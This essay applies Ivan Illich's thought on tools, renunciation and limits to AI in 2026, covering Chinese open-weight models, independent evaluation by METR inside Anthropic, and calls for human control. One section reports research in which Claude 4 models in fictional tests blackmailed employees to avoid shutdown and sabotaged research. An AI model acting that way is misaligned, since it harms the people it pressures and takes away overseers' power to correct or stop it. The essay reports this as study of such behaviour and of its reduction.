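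Illich said that for Plato, friendship was the flower of civic life and presupposed a city with its own customs. Modern people have no such city, so they have to begin with friendship and hope that a shared way of life will grow around it. Illich did this at his dining table, where he preferred to teach. He kept a candle lit for the next person who might knock, and a tax lawyer persuaded the American authorities to accept his cases of ordinary wine as a teaching expense. Hine's *The Other Shore of the Nile* recalls a 1996 conversation with Jerry Brown, the former governor of California, in which Illich chose hospitality as the word to which hope could be tied.

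Renunciation bears more directly on limits. Illich used the word to mean giving up something permitted to find out how attached one is to it and how well one can get along without it. When he first came to New York as a priest, his superior was so grouchy at breakfast that Illich asked whether he had offended him. The man had given up his cigar for Lent. Illich thought the late twentieth century offered many more things to give up. Some people would stop writing letters on a computer, others would stop promising their children that they would get degrees, and others would do without doctors. Illich himself left a tumour on his cheek untreated for many years and smoked opium to control the pain, as Cayley recounts in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*.

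These acts matter because they can restore the separation between people and their tools that the age of systems was supposed to have ended. Someone who has given up a device for six weeks knows that she is separate from it, and may discover what she wanted from it. Illich said that self-imposed limits prepare people, "perhaps even politically", to discuss what limits they want to set as a group of two, five or twelve friends, or perhaps as a neighbourhood. He called renunciation a simple way back to "a self which stands above the constraints of the world", so he cannot have thought that such a self was gone for good. He held that limits had become harder to set, and that people would have to start on a much smaller scale.

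It isn't clear how they would get from there to anything larger. Mitcham quotes Robert's remark that tools are compatible with freedom only if people can both take them up and put them down, which requires strict limits on the tools' power, size and number. So people need distance from their tools to set limits on them, but they can't keep that distance without limits. Renunciation breaks this circle for a few friends. But twelve people who give up their cars in Los Angeles still live in a city laid out for driving, and only a public decision could change that.

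Illich saw part of the problem. A whole parish used to give up meat on Fridays together, but there are now so many things one might renounce that "you can't easily give a social shape to them". His only evidence that renunciation helps people who feel powerless is what he said he had seen over fifteen or twenty years. Robert wanted a more political response and argued, in Ferraris's summary, that people who refuse to be subsystems need to build autonomous communities like those of the Zapatistas in southern Mexico.

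Leão accepts that the political proposals in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) belonged to their time, but he thinks the book can still help people recover the ability to imagine alternatives. He also points out that it already contained the virtues Illich later lived by. One was *eutrapelia*, Aristotle's word for pleasantness in conversation. The other was austerity, which Illich took from Aquinas and which excludes only enjoyments that distract from or destroy personal relations. Illich's later talk of friendship and renunciation was therefore less of a retreat from the book than it can seem.

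Leão's best evidence comes from his own village in Brazil. Tar roads built for big trucks are replacing the paths on which the peasants ride their horses, and riding a horse is becoming a mark of poverty. The villagers, he says, don't want trucks. They understand what the road is for and whom it serves, and they know from daily life what they would lose. They judge the road by their own purposes, as Illich in 1973 had imagined people could, but they lack the power to stop it.

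## Does the claim describe AI?

Illich died in 2002, twenty years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he made no claim about present AI. But he spoke about computers several times in the 1980s and 1990s, and his view of them changed as he moved from his theory of tools to his claim about systems.

### Machines that ape people

In March 1982 Illich addressed a symposium in Tokyo on "the computer-managed society". *Silence is a Commons*, the text of his talk, warned that "machines which ape people" were encroaching on every part of life and would "force people to behave like machines". People would have to communicate with the devices, and with each other, on the machines' terms, and whatever did not fit those terms would drop out of the culture. He said that people in programmed environments become indolent, impotent, narcissistic and apolitical, until "they demand to be managed". He mentioned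 observations of this but did not say who had made them.

Most of the talk was about commons, the parts of the environment that custom let everyone use. Illich's examples were village pastures, which English lords had fenced off, and the old streets of Mexico City, where people sold vegetables and held meetings before cars took over. He turned to sound only near the end. In 1926 the boat that brought him as an infant to his grandfather's island of Brač, off the Dalmatian coast, also brought the island's first loudspeaker. Until then all the islanders had spoken with more or less equally powerful voices, but now it mattered who had the microphone. Silence, which had also been a commons, became a resource that people with loudspeakers competed for. Illich thought computers could do something similar to speech, and make people "dependent on machines for speaking and for thinking" as they already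 depended on machines for moving.

Illich was repeating the argument he had made about cars in 1973, with the same remedy, rather than predicting chatbots. In 1982 he still thought a country could limit its computers. He hoped that Japan would become a model of "a new politics of self-limitation" in communication, and he wanted electronic devices to stay under political control, not just the control of experts.

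Five years later Illich gave a lecture in Washington to educators, engineers and scientists who were discussing technological literacy. The Spanish version, *La alfabetidad informática y el sueño cibernético*, distinguishes three effects of a technical device. An engineer can use it for a task. It can change social relations, as the telephone did when people began to trust the voices of speakers they could not see. It can also become a metaphor that shapes how people think, as the clock and the written page did. Illich set the first two aside and talked about the computer as a metaphor.

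His example came from the writer Morris Berman, whose friend Susan taught high school in northern Florida. When she set an essay, many of her students typed key words into their computers at home, collected material from data banks, arranged it and handed it in. One of them, Frank, stayed after class to show her his printout on drought and famine south of the Sahara. When she interrupted to ask what he felt about it, he said he did not know what she meant. Illich saw a rift between Susan's kind of mind, which treated words as planks of a bridge to somebody's feelings, and Frank's, which treated them as units of information.

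A student with a chatbot can now do Frank's homework in a minute. Teachers mostly worry about cheating or about what the student fails to learn, but Illich worried that Frank could not understand the question. The story is second-hand, Illich admitted to elaborating it, and a teenage boy's reluctance to discuss his feelings with a teacher can be explained without computers. But it shows that Illich would have looked at whether the student could understand the question.

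Illich also thought Frank was responsible for his own state of mind. Frank could treat the computer metaphor as an analytic device that leaves out more than it captures, or he could joke about it. Illich was equally critical of people like Susan who rejected computers on principle, and recommended that they play with one to keep their balance. By 1996 he was less hopeful, and told the Catholic philosophers in Los Angeles that many students had not found "a solid place to stand" from which to judge the new objects. In the same talk he mentioned "context-sensitive help". The phrase fits a present-day assistant much better, but he was describing the help menus of Windows 95, the program he took as a symbol of that world, and he gave them only a few words.

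### What his readers ask about AI

In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, the engineering professor Josh Brake applies Illich's 1973 test by asking whether the user controls the tool or the tool and its maker control the user. He first acknowledges that generative AI lets almost anyone turn an idea into a working program without knowing how to code, which sounds like Illich's hope that tools would let people shape their surroundings according to their own vision. But he argues that people who do this never acquire the skill they would have gained by struggling to write the program themselves. They come to depend on the tool, and the skills they already had may decline.

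Brake guesses that Illich would not have been optimistic about AI, but Brake himself thinks people could make it more convivial. His example is a small computer in his attic that cost about $100 and runs various programs. Nobody can force an upgrade on him or shut the service down, although he often has to fix problems he has caused himself. He would like AI tools that ordinary users can understand and modify, probably with a narrower range of uses than a general chatbot.

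In *A Forgotten Prophet Whose Time Has Come*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, also relies mainly on Illich's early theory. He extends Illich's criticism of schools and hospitals to software, calling the algorithms of the big technology companies "mathematical institutions" that reduce personal autonomy. But the essay devotes only a short passage to algorithms, and it appeared in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

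Only Dougald Hine uses the later claim, which he applies to universities in *On the other shore of today's Nile*, written for the Church of Sweden's journal of ideas in 2025. He draws on a speech in Bremen in the early 1990s, where Illich said that professors were turning into data producers who submitted their output to committees of other data producers. Illich saw faculties divided between those who wanted the university to manage information and those who valued it as a place for face-to-face argument. Hine thinks the first group has won, and that once scholars work as components of an information system it is "only logical" that "AI bots" should eventually replace them. This is his only mention of AI. He puts his hope in small schools where people study and eat around a table, rather than in better software.

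Illich's 1973 test applies to the device, so a better device can pass it, while his later claim is about the person who uses the device. If Frank's data banks had been on a cheap computer in his own attic, open to inspection and independent of any company, they would have met most of Brake's conditions, but Frank would still not have understood Susan. An office worker whose employer makes her use a chatbot has a tool that fails the 1973 test, but the later claim may not describe her if she knows exactly what she would rather be doing.

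None of these writers checks the later claim against particular events in AI. The comparisons below with three cases from 2026 are this report's own.

### Models that companies download

Open-weight models are the closest thing in commercial AI to what Brake wants. Their developers publish the numerical weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter a model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It followed a seven-month investigation that looked closely at the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the report, firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to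 customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

The chairmen fear that the companies will get stuck with the Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), a news story for The Record, reports a warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, however, those figures refer to the earlier replacement of Huawei and ZTE telephone network equipment, for which Congress paid $5 billion. The House Homeland Security Committee says that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Finding them is harder, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose where it came from. The licence terms may also get worse, since new licences already require some large users to negotiate separate agreements.

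Months of work is a real burden, but it hardly makes a company part of a system in Illich's late sense. According to Smalley, the three firms used the models to help customers, write code and take inventory. They could say what the models were for and compare them with others on price and performance. The Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the official announcement of the report, uses the language of addiction, but it also says the committees asked whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. That complaint is about whose models firms use. A firm that switched to an American model would depend on AI just as much as before. Illich's early theory, rather than his late one, explains why this might matter, since he held that some tools do damage whoever owns them.

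The late claim fits the companies' customers somewhat better. According to the foreword, most Americans encounter AI daily without knowing it, for instance when a pharmacy texts that a prescription is ready or a chatbot rebooks a trip. Someone who doesn't know a model is there cannot choose whether to use it, so she has lost the freedom that Illich thought distality gave a tool's user. But she wants her prescription for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

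### A device trained to refuse

Illich's hammer has a purpose, hammering, and it serves the intentions of whoever picks it up. Some AI developers now deliberately build devices that will not serve every intention. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its earlier Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed employees to avoid being shut down. In one transcript, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and it had access to emails that revealed an affair. Its reasoning was that it should use the emails as leverage because it could not serve the goal if it was shut down.

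The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The model's rate of misconduct, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant thinking through its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This data worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times the size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

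A model that has learned to weigh reasons in this way does not fit Illich's idea of a tool well, because it may decline to do what its user intends. It doesn't fit his idea of a system much better, because the model and its user remain separate. If anything, the model is more separate from its user than a hammer is, since in the advice conversations it has to respond to her as somebody else with a problem of her own.

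In the transcript, the model used blackmail to avoid being shut down, but survival was a means to a goal that people had assigned. The blackmail therefore only superficially supports Illich, who in his late interviews defined a system as something that seeks to survive. After the training on advice, the model reasoned in the same test that the company's leaders had legitimately approved the shutdown and that it should comply. A system whose only purpose was to survive would not do that. These tests used older models in invented situations, and Kutasov and colleagues call their methods only part of a solution and say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

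The closest match to AI in Illich's work may be the fallible angels to whom he traced the medieval idea of an instrument. A model that acts for someone else, follows reasons and sometimes makes mistakes has more in common with these angels than with a saw. If the comparison holds, AI revives something from the beginning of the age of tools. But the comparison is limited, because the scholastics thought of angels as persons with wills, and these experiments don't show that a model is one.

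The case can also be understood more simply. Claude learns its reasons from a document Anthropic calls a constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Anyone who uses Claude for her own purposes is therefore also dealing with Anthropic's. In 1973, without relying on a theory of systems, Illich complained that industrial tools let designers decide what other people may expect. Most people will be glad that Claude's designers ruled out blackmail, but its users did not make that decision.

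### Judging from inside the company

Illich thought that people inside a system lose the standpoint from which to judge it. In October 2026 Anthropic began an arrangement that assumes the opposite. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access like that of employees. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions. It also set conditions of independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

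Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It gave up any right to veto what they publish but kept the right to demand redactions in certain categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

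The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold the company used for AI that automates research. So people with company laptops looked at the company's evidence and publicly questioned part of its judgement, which they should not have been able to do if Illich's claim were true without exception.

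It is less clear how much others could learn from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, but readers cannot examine that material for themselves.

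SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, had rejected the whole idea in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first committed the company to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thought the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The November review answers part of this criticism, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

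Gyges's complaint concerns money, friendship and power, and a critic could make it about an auditor in any century. It doesn't depend on the evaluators seeing themselves as parts of a system. But the case reveals a difficulty Illich didn't face in 1973, when he could calculate a car's real speed from hours, wages and miles that any driver knew. With the most advanced AI, outsiders have to go inside the companies that build it to learn enough to judge. Illich wanted experts to find the range in which a threshold lies and citizens to choose the limit, but citizens can't choose well if they see only the experts' conclusions.

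### Choices and limits in late 2026

People still choose between models and sometimes refuse them. The firms in the House investigation picked Chinese models over American ones for ordinary business reasons, and the chairmen assume the firms could switch again. Brake runs his own software at home. In November 2026 The Record reported that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, because of cyber threats. United made that choice for its customers, some of whom would presumably have liked to keep their agents, but it still treated agents as something a company can keep out.

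Governments also still propose limits. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He was responding partly to a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

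*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the MP Liam Byrne worries that companies are beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". This phrase, now a standard way to talk about human control, comes from cybernetics. It treats the human as one part of a feedback circuit, which is exactly how Illich said people had learned to see themselves. But Byrne used it to warn about a loss of control and to ask the prime minister what he would do about it. He could speak the language of systems and still want a limit, so the language alone can't have taken away the standpoint from which people set limits.

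Burnham's principle is still far from the kind of limit Illich had in mind, such as a speed limit of 15 miles an hour, because "control" can't be measured the way speed can. The institute's letter, as Byrne quotes it, says that AI companies are already using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, but that it is highly uncertain how far this will go. To set a limit, a government would have to decide what to cap, perhaps the share of this work that a company may hand over to its models. Illich would also have asked who was deciding, since a G20 deal is an agreement between governments and he wanted the people who live with a tool to set its limits.
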